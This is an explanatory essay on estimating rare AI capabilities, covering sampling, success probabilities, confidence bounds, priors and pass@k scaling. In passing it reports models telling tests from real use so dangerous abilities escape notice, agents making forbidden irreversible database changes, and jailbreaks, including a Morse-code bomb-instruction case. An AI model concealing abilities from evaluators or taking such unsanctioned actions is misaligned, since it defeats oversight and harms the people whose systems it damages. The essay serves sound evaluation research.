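# Predicting Unlikely AI Capabilities with Large Consequences

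## What it means for a capability to be unlikely

An AI capability is something an AI system can do at least sometimes, given suitable instructions, tools and time. A capability is unlikely if the system rarely succeeds when it tries, if few systems built in the same way would have it, or if informed people doubt that any system will have it soon. Most of these capabilities interest no one, but a few matter a great deal because a single success would have large consequences. For example, if an AI system could take over a power grid's control software once in ten thousand attempts, that one success might matter more than everything else the system ever did.

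Two questions are central to this subject: why anyone should spend effort on abilities that will probably never appear, and how anyone can foresee such an ability, let alone quantify it, without a single example to study. The answers to both depend on what "unlikely" means, and in ordinary use the word has at least three meanings.

### Models, sampling and tests

A *language model* is a program that continues a piece of text, which it handles as tokens (words or fragments of words). Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, describe the model's core as a function that takes a list of tokens and returns a score for every token in the vocabulary. The scores depend on the model's weights, a very large set of numbers that developers do not write by hand.

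A *training run* is the process that sets those numbers. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) divides it into two main stages. In pre-training, which takes weeks or months, developers expose the model to enormous amounts of data, and an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the model's output is wrong. Post-training then refines the model, for instance by rewarding good outputs and penalising bad ones. Training involves random choices, so two runs of the same recipe can produce different models.

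Once training is over the weights stay put, but the answers still vary. Software converts the scores into probabilities, draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. This is *sampling*. If $z_i$ is the score of token $i$, the usual conversion is

$$P(i) = \frac{e^{z_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/\tau}}$$

where $\tau$ is a setting called the temperature. As *Large Language Models* (2026) explains, a low temperature concentrates the probability on the likeliest token, and a high one gives rare tokens more of a chance. The effect is large. Take a token whose score lies 5 points below the favourite's. At a temperature of 1 it is about 150 times less likely than the favourite; at 2, about 12 times; at 0.5, about 22,000 times. One unusual token early on can send the whole output down another path, and *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) notes that the same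 request for computer code, sent twice, may bring back a renamed variable or an entirely different algorithm. At a temperature of zero the model always takes the top-scoring token, and the outputs should then be identical. In practice they may not be: *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) points out that some variation persists even then, because of how the computing system carries out the calculation.

An *agent* is a language model with additional software, called scaffolding, that lets it plan, use tools and act on its surroundings over many steps. The model samples its output at every step, and the surroundings respond to each action, so two attempts at the same task can diverge widely.

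A *capability evaluation* is a test of what an AI system can and cannot do. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) lists purposes for these tests ranging from comparing systems to predicting whether upcoming models could cause catastrophic harm. A test needs queries and a rule for what counts as success. If the ability is adding two-digit numbers, a query is a pair of numbers and success is the right sum. A test also needs a set-up. Harding and Sharadin count the sampling method, the random seed, content filters and any hidden instructions as background conditions, separate from the model itself. A report that the model failed therefore always means that it failed under those conditions.

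Some definitions of capability set a high bar for how often a model must succeed. Harding and Sharadin say a model has a capability if it would reliably succeed if it "tried". *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) requires an average score that is well above a baseline and survives small changes of wording. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) uses a minimum success probability, partly to exclude lucky guesses. This strictness is reasonable, because a program that types random eight-digit codes will open a combination safe about once in a hundred million tries, and nobody would call it a safe-cracker. The strict standard suits someone deciding whether to rely on a model, but the owner of the safe cares about any success, lucky or not. For that purpose, it is better to count a model as capable if it succeeds at least sometimes, as long as the success rate is always stated. By this standard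 the program can open the safe, but with odds of one in a hundred million, a single try poses little risk to the owner.

### Three probabilities

The *chance per attempt*, written $p$, is the probability that a given system succeeds at a given task on one try. It depends on both the system and its settings, so a better tool can change it quickly. The *chance per training run* is the probability that a model trained in a given way ends up with the capability. It is a property of the training method. A *credence* is the probability that a forecaster assigns given what he or she knows, so it can change even if no AI system does.

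A forecaster's credence that a model has an ability can differ greatly from how often the model succeeds at it. For example, a hypothetical agent with access to a town's network might seize control of the water pumps within a day. In this example, a model has the ability if it succeeds at least once in 100,000 attempts, and the credence is the probability the forecaster assigns to a particular model having it.

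| Situation | Chance per attempt | Chance per training run | Credence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every model from the recipe succeeds now and then, and testers have logged several successes by this one | 1 in 10,000 | near 100% | near 100% |
| One model in fifty acquires the ability and then usually succeeds; the forecaster has watched this one do it | 90% | 2% | near 100% |
| Every model acquires the ability and usually succeeds; nobody has tested one, and all weaker models failed | 90% | near 100% | 1% |

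The 1% in the last row may be a sensible estimate for a forecaster whose only evidence is that weaker models failed. But it reflects the forecaster's information, and the pumps are in as much danger as in the row above.

Mixing up the columns leads to errors. The recipe in the middle row has a 2% chance of producing a model above the cut-off, and such a model succeeds in 90% of attempts. An untested model from this recipe therefore has a 1.8% chance of succeeding on its first attempt (ignoring any success by a model below the cut-off). A forecaster would give the same probability for a different recipe whose models all succeed in 1.8% of attempts. But if the first attempt succeeds, the forecast for the second should rise to 90% for the first recipe and stay at 1.8% for the other. The initial 1.8% figure is correct for both recipes, but it omits what the forecaster most needs to know, which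 is how likely a model that succeeds once is to succeed again.

### Hidden, unused, unimagined and absent abilities

A capability can seem unlikely because it was poorly tested. Testers often do too little *elicitation*, the work of getting a system to show what it can do through prompting, tools or further training. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic studies of AI capabilities, cites an observation by the evaluation group Apollo Research that models which fail without tools or scaffolding often succeed once they have them. It also cites results from METR, another evaluation group, in which differences in elicitation mattered much more on some agent tasks than differences between model versions. A hidden ability of this sort has a low chance of appearing per attempt under the tester's conditions, but its chance may be high under someone else's. *The Master Key Hypothesis* calls abilities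 "latent" if prompting or steering can bring them out, and "absent" if they need further training. Sometimes the model's own behaviour hides the ability. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous capabilities could escape notice before release.

Other abilities are easy to find but go unused. What a model tends to do is its *propensity*, and *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) argues that evaluations of propensity often conflate it with capability. *Learned but Not Expressed* (2026) gives a harmless example of the gap between the two, involving solutions that rely on something other than ordinary cause and effect, such as supernatural elements. When researchers asked for such content, three models supplied it in 80 to 87% of cases. The study presents these figures as evidence that the ability is present and does not claim to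 have measured its frequency. In general, how often a behaviour occurs is how often the model attempts it multiplied by the chance that each attempt succeeds. One success in 10,000 conversations might mean constant attempts that nearly always fail, or a single attempt that was almost certain to succeed. In the second case, a user who asks for the behaviour might get it every time.

There are also abilities that nobody has thought of. Europeans believed all swans were white until they came across black ones in Australia in 1697, and Nassim Taleb, a writer on risk, used the term *black swan* for events that are rare, extreme in their impact and predictable only in retrospect. Some writers drop the rarity and apply the term to any important event that a forecaster's picture of the world leaves out. That version is more useful here because it distinguishes "unimagined" from "improbable". The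 pump ability is not a black swan in this sense, however small its probability, because someone has described it and can estimate how likely it is. Conversely, a model might have an ability that it would display at the first request, but that nobody has thought to request. A forecaster can set aside some credence for "something not on my list", but this gives little guidance about what to test. Such surprises are fairly plausible with large models. Anthropic's *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022) describes how their average error on text is predictable while their specific capabilities are not.

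Finally, an ability may be impossible. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can decide, for every program, whether it will ever halt, and no amount of training will change that. An ability that one model lacks, however, may appear in the next. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* uses "statistical impossibility" in this weaker sense, to mean that a correct answer has effectively zero probability under a model's current weights.

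The sampling formula never gives a token a probability of exactly zero, so in principle a model could emit any text, including a correct proof that has eluded every mathematician. The probability can be exactly zero if the sampling settings discard the least likely tokens. Even without such settings, a text of a thousand tokens, each with a one-in-ten chance, has a probability of $10^{-1000}$. It is therefore usually more useful to ask how likely an output is than whether the model could ever produce it.

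### Three hard cases

Suppose a model fails a task in ten runs out of ten. Those runs may not be ten separate attempts. If the tester set the temperature to zero, they are close to being one attempt repeated ten times. If the model declined the request each time, it never attempted the task, and the test measured propensity rather than capability. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) lists more mundane causes of a single failure, including unstable generation, ambiguous wording and trouble reading the answer, and treats such a failure as an observation rather than a diagnosis. Ambiguous wording can affect all ten runs. If all ten runs were fair tests, the model very probably lacks the capability in the sense of reliable success. Whether it can succeed at least sometimes remains open, because a model that succeeds one time in twenty will still fail ten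 times in a row about 60% of the time.

Suppose a developer follows one recipe ten times, changing only the seed, the number that fixes the random choices in training, and three of the ten models can do the task. The chance per training run is about 30%, though ten runs give only a rough estimate. These results don't determine the chance of success per attempt. If the three capable models always succeed and the other seven always fail, the average success rate is also 30%, but no individual model has that rate. A forecaster's credence that an eleventh model has the ability should start near 30% and will change sharply once someone tests it. In this case, the ability is moderately unlikely to appear in a new training run, even though three of the existing models are almost certain to show it.

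An ability is hardest to assess when no test for it exists. Sometimes people can say what success would be but cannot run the trial, because it would take years or would itself do the damage. The chance of success per attempt is then well defined, but nobody can measure it directly, so people have only a credence about it. A substitute test may inform that credence. Harding and Sharadin imagine a man named Kevin who claims to recognise forged Ming vases but is tested only on Yuan vases. His results are evidence about his ability with Ming vases only to the extent that the two kinds of vase are similar. Likewise, results from a simulated water network are evidence about a real one only to the extent that the two networks are similar. In other cases, nobody can say what success would be. The claim "The model can manipulate society" has no definite probability until someone specifies what would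 count as an attempt and what would count as a success.

In April 2025 more than 100 participants from 11 countries met in Singapore to agree on what AI safety research should tackle. The resulting *Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Tegmark, Mindermann and colleagues, 2025) concludes that current tests cannot rule out a given harmful capability. Among the research needs it lists are "methods for cheaply inferring the existence of rare or suppressed system capabilities". Efficiency matters because a brute-force search for something that happens once in a million attempts takes on the order of a million attempts. The paper gives the example of a system that consistently provided bomb-building instructions when asked in Morse code, which people discovered only after its release. That ability was hidden rather than rare, because anyone who found the right way to ask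 could get the instructions reliably.

A year later, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) repeated the request almost word for word, but without "cheaply". It added that the worst behaviour found in an assessment is typically only a lower bound on the worst the model could do, and that no established method can estimate that worst case with high confidence.

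## How a small chance of success can have a large effect

An AI system that almost always fails at a task can still have a large effect by succeeding once. The argument for this has five premises:

1. The system can succeed, so its chance per attempt $p$ is above zero.
2. There will be many attempts.
3. One success is enough.
4. Someone can recognise the success and then keep or copy it, or else nobody can undo it.
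5. The effect of the success is large.

If all five conditions hold and the number of attempts is much larger than $1/p$, a large effect is likely even though any single attempt will almost certainly fail.

The argument fails if any of its premises is false. If success is impossible, more attempts achieve nothing. If there are only a few attempts, success stays unlikely. Ten attempts with a one in a million chance each give a total chance of about one in 100,000. Some tasks need more than one success. An agent running a power station has to get things right every hour of the year, so one that manages it in one hour out of a thousand is useless. If a task takes three successes in a row at one in a thousand each, the odds fall to one in a billion. A success also matters little if its effect is small, or if nobody can tell it from the failures and it has no lasting effect of its own.

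If the premise is false, that rules out only this route to a large effect. For example, a system that can never seize control of a town's water pumps might still break them while trying.

A discovery such as a correct proof is worth little until somebody notices that it is correct, whereas an accident such as a toxic leak does damage whether or not anyone knows the cause. Copying can also make a success more important than it first appears. Quanta Magazine reports that after one AI solution to a mathematical problem, related techniques were used to solve other important problems within a few days.

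### The chance of at least one success

Suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability $p$ and that the attempts are independent, which means that the result of one has no bearing on the chances of the others. One attempt fails with probability $1-p$. Two attempts both fail with probability $(1-p)^2$, and $n$ attempts all fail with probability $(1-p)^n$. In every other case there is at least one success, so

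$$P(\text{at least one success}) = 1-(1-p)^n \approx 1-e^{-np}$$

The approximation is good when $p$ is small. The product $np$ is the average number of successes in a campaign of $n$ attempts.

If each attempt has a one-in-a-million chance of success ($p$), a million attempts produce one success on average ($np = 1$). The number of successes varies by chance, so the probability of at least one is about 63%. About 37% of such campaigns have no success, another 37% have exactly one, and the remaining 26% have two or more. Three million attempts would raise the chance of at least one success to 95%, and 100,000 attempts would lower it to less than 10%.

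Very large numbers of attempts are realistic for a popular product. Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT has more than 1.2 billion weekly users. If each of them made one independent attempt at something with a one-in-a-billion chance of success, $np$ would be 1.2 and the chance of at least one success would be about 70%. But most users never try any given task. If one user in a thousand tried it once, there would be 1.2 million attempts and the chance would drop to about 0.12%. A forecaster therefore needs the number of attempts at the specific task, because the number of users is only an upper limit on how many people could make them.

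Software can make attempts too. OpenAI said in 2026 that its APIs, which let other people's programs use its models, were processing more than 15 billion tokens a minute. If an attempt takes 10,000 tokens, that is enough for a million attempts every 40 seconds. But if an attempt takes an agent days of work, the number of attempts may stay in the hundreds.

In practice the chance also varies from one attempt to the next. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, consider people who ask a model in many different ways how to make chlorine gas. If query $i$ has its own probability $p_i$ of drawing out the instructions, and the model answers each query once, the chance that at least one answer contains them is

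$$1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i)$$

They call this the aggregate risk. Much of it often comes from the few queries with the highest $p_i$, but it can be large even if every $p_i$ is low. They also point out that a test typically has hundreds or thousands of queries, while models in public use handle billions a day. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, a summary of the same work, gives the example of a jailbreak (a trick for getting past a model's safeguards) that fails thousands of times in testing and then works after a million real attempts. If each attempt has a one-in-a-million chance of working, 5,000 test attempts would have only about a 0.5% chance of revealing the problem.

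### Why checking matters

If a wrong answer does little harm and someone can verify a right one, a system that rarely succeeds can be nearly as useful as one that reliably does. The user can run it repeatedly until an answer passes the check. If each attempt costs $c$, each check costs $v$, and an attempt succeeds with probability $p$, the average cost of a success is $(c+v)/p$. A system that succeeds 1% of the time, at $1 for each attempt and its check, is therefore about as useful as one that always succeeds and costs $100 per use, though the user may wait longer for an answer.

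Mathematics comes close to this ideal. In September 2026 the research organisation Epoch AI released a test built on problems that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or popularised. Thomas Bloom, who runs a catalogue of Erdős problems, picked 68 that he considered both significant and difficult, all still unsolved that August (Epoch AI, *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős*, 2026). An AI system has to prove or disprove each statement in Lean, a programming language for mathematical proofs. A separate program then checks whether the proof is valid, so no person has to.

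Epoch AI gave five models one attempt at each of 68 problems, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours per attempt. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two and the other four models solved none. Astra's 3% success rate implies a cost of roughly $10,000 per solution, which Adamczewski and Bloom suggest in *FrontierMath Erdős* may be modest for an important open problem. Epoch AI also ran further attempts with bigger budgets and different set-ups, and reports that Astra solved five of the 68 problems across all attempts. The total cost was more than $220,000, or about $44,000 per solved problem. One of the five dates from 1931, and Erdős called it perhaps his first serious problem.

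Without an automatic checker, Astra might have produced 68 arguments with no indication of which two were right. Adamczewski and Bloom describe another project, First Proof, that relies on human judgement instead. Thirty expert referees reviewed its 39 submissions, with two or three referees for each. If every submission needed that much review, a system with a success rate of one in a thousand would exhaust its referees long before it produced a correct result.

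The checker also has to be very accurate. Suppose that one answer in a million is right and that the checker wrongly accepts one bad answer in a thousand. In a million attempts, it will accept about a thousand wrong answers along with the one right answer. Generally, the checker's rate of false acceptance has to be well below $p$ for people to trust the answers it accepts. The Lean checker probably meets this standard for proofs. No quick and cheap check of a proposed drug or a military plan comes close to meeting it.

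A theoretical argument suggests that models will produce many bad answers for each good one. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues, 2026) considers statements that a model's training data make plausible but don't show to be true or false. If a fraction $\gamma$ of the statements of this kind that the model produces are true, it makes $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ discoveries for every falsehood. That is one discovery per falsehood if half are true, and 999 falsehoods per discovery if one in a thousand is true. More ambitious guesses are less likely to be true, so whoever checks them has more work to do for each discovery.

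Even a perfect proof checker only tests whether a proof is correct. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's vice president of science, claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems. In fact, the model had found solutions in existing papers that Bloom didn't know about (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Lean could not have caught that mistake, because a correct proof passes the check even if it has already been published.

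We also can't tell from a verified success how rare it was. When OpenAI announced ten new mathematical results in August 2026, at a claimed cost of less than $2,000 each, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) noted that the company hadn't said how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on and failed to solve. Adamczewski and Bloom call such announcements "a numerator without a denominator". The ten proofs are just as valuable without that information, but nobody can calculate $p$, the chance of success, from them.

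### When failures are costly

Things look very different when each failure carries a serious cost. Imagine an agent that attacks a guarded computer network. On each attempt it breaks in with probability $p$, the defenders catch it and shut it out for good with probability $q$, and otherwise nothing happens and it tries again. Its chance of ever breaking in is

$$p+(1-p-q)p+(1-p-q)^2p+\dots=\frac{p}{p+q}$$

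If each attempt has a one-in-a-million chance of success ($p$) and a 1% chance of being caught ($q$), the agent's chance of succeeding before it is caught is about one in 10,000, even with unlimited time. If it had no risk of being caught, unlimited time would make success certain. This is why a safe that locks after three wrong codes is much more secure than one that doesn't, even if both have the same number of possible codes.

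Many separate attackers can restore the original odds. If 10,000 agents each have an independent one-in-10,000 chance of getting in before the defenders catch them, the chance that at least one gets in is again 63%. This assumes the defenders learn nothing from the agents they catch. If the first few failures expose the weakness that all the agents rely on, and the defenders repair it, the rest have no chance.

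An attacker may also be able to practise in private on a copy of the target's software. An agent can fail a million times on the copy without alerting anyone, then use only the method that worked. The search for weaknesses in ciphers works the same way. Willison mentions that Anthropic spent $100,000 on tokens to find cryptographic weaknesses with its model Claude. A wrong idea in such a search wastes a little money and alerts nobody. So $p$ on a live system can greatly understate the danger if the hardest part is finding a method and the method transfers to the live system.

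Sometimes the failures harm other people. A medical chatbot that makes a brilliant diagnosis once in 10,000 consultations does more harm than good if patients act on the other 9,999 answers. The same chatbot could be valuable to a laboratory that tests every suggestion before anyone acts on it.

### Attempts that succeed or fail together

The main objection to the argument is that real attempts are not independent. If a forecaster gives each of a hundred independent attempts a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 63%. But suppose every attempt is someone typing the same password into the same system, and the forecaster thinks there is a 1% chance that the password is right. Each attempt still has a 1% chance, but either all of them work or none does, so the chance of at least one success is only 1%.

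Most cases fall between these two. The table below compares forecasters who all give the first attempt a 1% chance, but for different reasons.

| What the forecaster believes | 1 attempt | 100 attempts | 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every attempt has an independent 1% chance | 1% | 63% | nearly 100% |
| 50% credence that each attempt has an independent 2% chance; otherwise success is impossible | 1% | 43% | 50% |
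| 10% credence that each attempt has an independent 10% chance; otherwise success is impossible | 1% | 10% | 10% |
| 1% credence that every attempt works; otherwise none does | 1% | 1% | 1% |

The chance of at least one success can't exceed the forecaster's credence that success is possible, however many attempts there are. But every row has an average of one success per hundred attempts. A shared cause makes it less likely that any attempt succeeds, but raises the average number of successes when at least one does. If each success did the same amount of additional damage, the expected total damage would be the same in all four rows. The chance of at least one success matters here because the argument assumes that one is enough to have a large effect.

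Dependence between attempts can also raise the chance of success. The safe-opening program that types random codes has a 63% chance of success in a hundred million tries. A program that works through the codes in order is certain to succeed within the same number of tries, because it never repeats a wrong code. An agent that learns from its mistakes will also succeed more often than the formula predicts, because its chance of success rises as it makes more attempts.

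The repeated attempts at Erdős problems show how strong shared causes can be. Astra solved problem 74 in all six of its attempts and problem 126 in all four. It solved problem 1 in two of four attempts, and problems 548 and 571 in one of three each. It made 172 attempts at 56 other problems and solved none of them. In total, 14 of 192 attempts succeeded, or about 7%. If every attempt had had an independent 7% chance, the successes would have been spread over about 13 problems on average, rather than five. Epoch AI varied the budgets and set-ups, so the comparison is rough, but success clearly depended mostly on which problem Astra was working on.

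Repeated attempts still helped on some problems. Someone who had tried problem 548 or 571 only once would probably have concluded that Astra couldn't solve it. On problem 74, the later successes added little, since one disproof was enough to establish the result. Adamczewski and Bloom's first impression is that the six disproofs amount to three distinct arguments.

Some of the problems are also related. Seven of the 68 concern Sidon sets, which are sets of numbers whose pairwise sums are all different. Adamczewski and Bloom say a single new insight might settle all seven, though they would find that very surprising.

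Attempts are closest to independent when their results vary mainly because of random sampling, or when they differ in many unrelated ways. A million people each asking a chatbot for the same forbidden recipe in their own words is a fairly good example. The model may refuse nearly all of them, but its answers depend on thousands of small differences in wording and on random draws at every token. Attacks on a million unrelated companies are also fairly independent, since each company has its own software and employees.

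The shared-cause case better describes many copies of one model working on one target. If the task depends on a fact that the model never learned, every copy will lack it, whereas someone in a large group of people might have learned it. The target may also be the shared cause. If the pump controller has no flaw that the agent can exploit, repeated attempts can't create one. Repeated attempts also won't help if a content filter blocks every answer on a topic. In these cases, it is better to estimate the chance that the shared condition holds, and then the chance of success per attempt if it does, than to put a single average into the formula.

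### When the chance may be zero

A more basic objection is that $p$ may be exactly zero, in which case no number of attempts will help. For example, a conjecture may be independent of the axioms that a proof checker accepts, so neither it nor its negation can be proved from them. Another of Epoch AI's tests, FrontierMath: Open Problems, often asks for a particular mathematical object, such as a graph or a polynomial. For each problem, Epoch AI provides a program called a verifier that can check a proposed solution, although nobody knows one. If the requested object does not exist, every attempt must fail. Adamczewski and Bloom cite an estimate that 10 to 40% of the problems in that set are unsolvable for this reason. The Erdős test largely avoids the difficulty because a model can also succeed by proving a conjecture false.

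A chance can also be so small that it is effectively zero, as with the thousand-token text whose probability is $10^{-1000}$. If every weekly user of ChatGPT made a billion attempts a day for a century, the chance of seeing the text once would still be less than $10^{-977}$. The first premise is therefore useful only if there is reason to think that $p$ is not tiny compared with $1/n$.

A model's estimated chance of making a scientific discovery depends heavily on what one assumes about unknown truths. Uzunoglu and colleagues start from a theory by Kalai and Vempala, in which every statement missing from the training data is equally likely to be true and true statements are exponentially rarer than false ones. A model then has practically no chance of discovering anything, because it can only guess at random among statements that are almost all false. This result depends on treating all guesses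 as equally good. Uzunoglu and colleagues instead assume that existing knowledge makes some unseen statements much more plausible than others. They also trained models that recovered chemical formulas and changes to DNA sequences from test sets newer than the models' knowledge.

Repeated failure by one system is weak evidence that success is impossible for everyone. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that 17 of the 68 problems had been solved by 29 October 2026, many of them through OpenAI's release of over 700 proofs that month. Astra had failed to solve twelve of those 17 in all of Epoch AI's earlier attempts. Its chance of solving those twelve with that budget and those tools may well have been close to zero, but $p$ was different for a different system.

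A forecaster who suspects that success is impossible can treat that possibility as another hidden fact that affects every attempt. She might give 90% credence to $p$ being zero and 10% to $p$ being one in a million, with independent attempts in the second case. Her chance of at least one success is then about 6% after a million attempts and just under 10% after five million. Further attempts add very little, because the chance cannot exceed 10%. Whether such a chance should change anyone's plans depends on the stakes and on how much she trusts her 10% estimate.

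## What a test without a single success shows

If a system fails a task in all $n$ attempts, its probability of success $p$ may still be above zero. But the failures rule out large values of $p$, and the more attempts there are, the smaller the values they rule out.

### The rule of three

Statisticians conventionally reject a value of $p$ if it makes the observed result less than 5% likely. For $n$ independent failures, the largest value that survives is the one for which

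$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \quad \text{so} \quad p = 1-0.05^{1/n}$$

This value is the 95% upper confidence bound. Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, $0.05^{1/n}$ is about $e^{-3/n}$, which for large $n$ is about $1-3/n$. The bound is therefore roughly $3/n$, an approximation statisticians call the rule of three.

Ten failures exclude any $p$ above 26% (the approximation gives 30%), and 300 failures exclude any $p$ above 1%. Excluding a chance of one in a million takes about three million failures. That may be feasible for a short question to a chatbot, but it isn't feasible for long agent tasks. At the $300 limit Epoch AI set for each attempt at an Erdős problem, three million attempts could cost $900 million. This is one reason testers divide long tasks into steps.

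A system whose success rate is below the 1% bound could also succeed many times outside the test. With a one-in-10,000 chance per attempt, it would succeed about a hundred times in a million attempts.

If a system fails 300 times at one task, the bound applies only to that task. If it fails once at each of 300 tasks drawn at random from a larger collection, the bound applies to its average success rate over the collection. The system might still succeed every time on one in every 200 tasks in the collection, since a random draw of 300 would include none of those tasks 22% of the time.

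### What to believe after 300 failures

The 95% describes the method. If $p$ is above the bound, a tester who uses this method will wrongly exclude it at most 5% of the time. This does not mean that $p$ has a 95% chance of being below the bound. To calculate that chance, a forecaster needs a prior, which states how likely she thought each value of $p$ was before the test. She then applies Bayes' rule by multiplying the prior weight of each value by $(1-p)^n$, the probability of the failures given that value, and rescaling the weights to add up to 1.

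If she starts by treating every success rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely, her chance of success on the next attempt is $1/(n+2)$ after $n$ failures, or 1 in 302 after 300. Other priors give very different answers. The table compares four forecasters who have seen the same 300 failures.

| Belief before the test | Credence that $p$ is exactly zero, after the test | Chance that the next attempt succeeds | Chance of at least one success in the next million attempts |
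|---|---|---|---|
| Every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely | 0% | 1 in 302 | 99.97% |
| Every order of magnitude from one in a billion up to 1 is equally likely | 0% | 1 in 4,300 | 56% |
| 50% credence that $p$ is exactly zero; otherwise as in the first row | 99.7% | 1 in 91,000 | 0.3% |
| 50% credence that $p$ is exactly zero; otherwise as in the second row | 59% | 1 in 10,500 | 23% |

All four would compute the same confidence bound of 1%, but their forecasts for a million attempts run from 0.3% to near certainty.

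The third row appears to show strong evidence that the task is impossible, mostly because of the forecaster's prior. This forecaster assumed that if the task was possible, $p$ was probably well above 1%, and 300 failures are strong evidence against a value that high. The forecaster in the last row also considered that the task might be possible but very hard, so the failures only raise her credence in "impossible" from 50% to 59%. Three hundred failures are practically as likely when $p$ is one in a billion as when it is zero, so the test can't distinguish the two cases. A forecaster who wants to favour one needs another argument, such as a proof that the task can't be done.

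### Tasks that fail eight times in a row

Some recent experiments returned to tasks that a system had never solved. In *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)*, Nguyen (2026) tested a coding agent on problems reported in public Python software. The agent runs on Gemma 4 E4B, a small model from Google, and a task counts as solved if hidden tests pass after the agent changes the code. The agent attempted each of 128 tasks eight times. It solved ten every time, 35 sometimes, and the other 83 never.

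Eight failures exclude only a $p$ above 31%. Two modified versions of the agent also attempted the 83 unsolved tasks, in a total of 664 runs. Ten of those runs succeeded, on seven tasks. A task that an agent solves one time in ten will stay unsolved in eight runs 43% of the time, so one would expect the original agent to solve a few of these tasks in further runs too. Nguyen therefore does not conclude that the modifications made the seven tasks solvable.

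If the modifications made little difference, these runs are also a rough check on the priors. Someone who thought every value of $p$ equally likely would expect a one-in-ten chance of success after eight failures, or about 66 successes in 664 runs. There were only ten, which suggests that $p$ was zero or close to it for many of these tasks.

The opposite mistake is to pool the failures. The original agent failed 664 times on those 83 tasks (eight runs each). The rule of three would give a bound of 0.45%, or three successes in the next 664 runs, but there were ten. The rule doesn't apply because Nguyen chose the 83 tasks for having no successes, and a group chosen that way will include tasks on which the agent was merely unlucky. A valid bound needs a set of tasks that the tester fixed before seeing any results.

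*No Task Fails Every Time* (Khurdi, 2026) used repeated runs to study the safety of AI agents. Nine models attempted 20 tasks on simulated business databases, for a total of 2,128 runs. Khurdi compared each database before and after the run to see whether the agent had made an irreversible change it should not have. Because "success" here means making such a change, a run that does no damage counts as a failure in the sense used above.

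Among the four models used to develop the test, 13 model-task pairs produced damage at least once in eight runs. On average, a single run of one of these pairs would have caused no damage 80% of the time. For three other models, which Khurdi had set aside, the figure was 57.5%, but it is based on only five pairs and Khurdi calls it underpowered. Claude Opus 4.6 did damage on one task, in 5 of 32 runs. At that rate (about 16%), four runs in a row without damage are still slightly more likely than not, and an auditor needs about 18 runs to bring the chance of missing the problem below 5%.

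The true miss rate may well be higher than 80%, because the average includes only combinations that the tester saw do damage. A combination that does damage in 1% of runs has a 92% chance of doing none in eight runs, in which case it would be left out. The study also can't show how common such damage is in ordinary use, because Khurdi designed the tasks so that damage would be neither very rare nor certain.

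No combination did damage in every run, which is another count of zero and the source of the study's title. From the five combinations in the held-out models, Khurdi calculates that up to 45.1% of damage-producing combinations could still do damage every time. The rule of three would have given 60%, so the exact formula is worth using when $n$ is as low as five.

### Why the success rate over many tasks keeps rising

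Evaluators often give a system several attempts at each task and report *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) contrasts this with *pass^k*, the chance that all $k$ succeed. An agent that solves a task half the time has a pass@5 of 97% and a pass^5 of 3%. Pass@k is the relevant number for an ability that matters even if it works only once.

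The chance of at least one success in $k$ independent attempts at a task is $1-(1-p)^k$, where $p$ is the chance of success on each attempt. For a set of tasks, the expected share solved is the average of that expression over the tasks, which can be much lower than the formula gives for the average $p$. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, drew up to 10,000 answers per problem from several models. On programming-competition problems, the small model Gemma-2B solved 0.02% with one attempt per problem and 7.1% with 10,000. If every problem had had the same 0.02% chance, 10,000 attempts would have solved about 86% of them. Instead, the model had a reasonable chance of solving a few problems with repeated attempts, and little or no chance of solving most. On a set of real software problems, another model went from solving 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250.

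An invented example shows why such curves keep climbing. Suppose a third of the tasks have a $p$ of one in ten, a third one in a thousand, and a third one in 100,000. With ten attempts at each task, the system solves about 22% of them, nearly all from the easiest group. With 1,000 attempts it solves 55%, including all of the easiest group and more than half of the middle one. With 100,000 attempts it solves 88%, including more than half of the hardest group. The chance of continued failure on any one task falls exponentially with the number of attempts, but the overall curve keeps climbing because harder tasks are still mostly unsolved when the easier ones are finished.

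Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, worked out when this produces a regular curve. Suppose that for values of $p$ near zero, the density of tasks is $C p^{b-1}$ for some constants $C$ and $b$. The share of tasks still unsolved after $k$ attempts is then, for large $k$,

$$\int_0^1 (1-p)^k\, C p^{b-1}\, dp \approx C\int_0^\infty e^{-kp} p^{b-1}\, dp = C\,\Gamma(b)\, k^{-b}$$

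where $\Gamma(b)$ is a constant that depends only on $b$. This is a power law: each tenfold increase in attempts divides the unsolved share by the same factor, $10^b$. If $b$ is 0.3, ten times as many attempts roughly halve it. Schaeffer and colleagues also prove the converse under mild conditions, so a power law in the results implies a tail of very hard tasks. They found such tails in the results of small models on mathematics problems and in attempts to jailbreak leading models. The exception was a version of Llama 3 that gave way to every harmful prompt within the permitted number of attempts. It had no hard tail, and its failure rate fell faster than any power law. *A Simple Model of Inference Scaling Laws* (2024) had already reproduced curves of this kind by assuming that task difficulty follows a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, and *More Bang for the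 Buck* (2026) derives the same law again.

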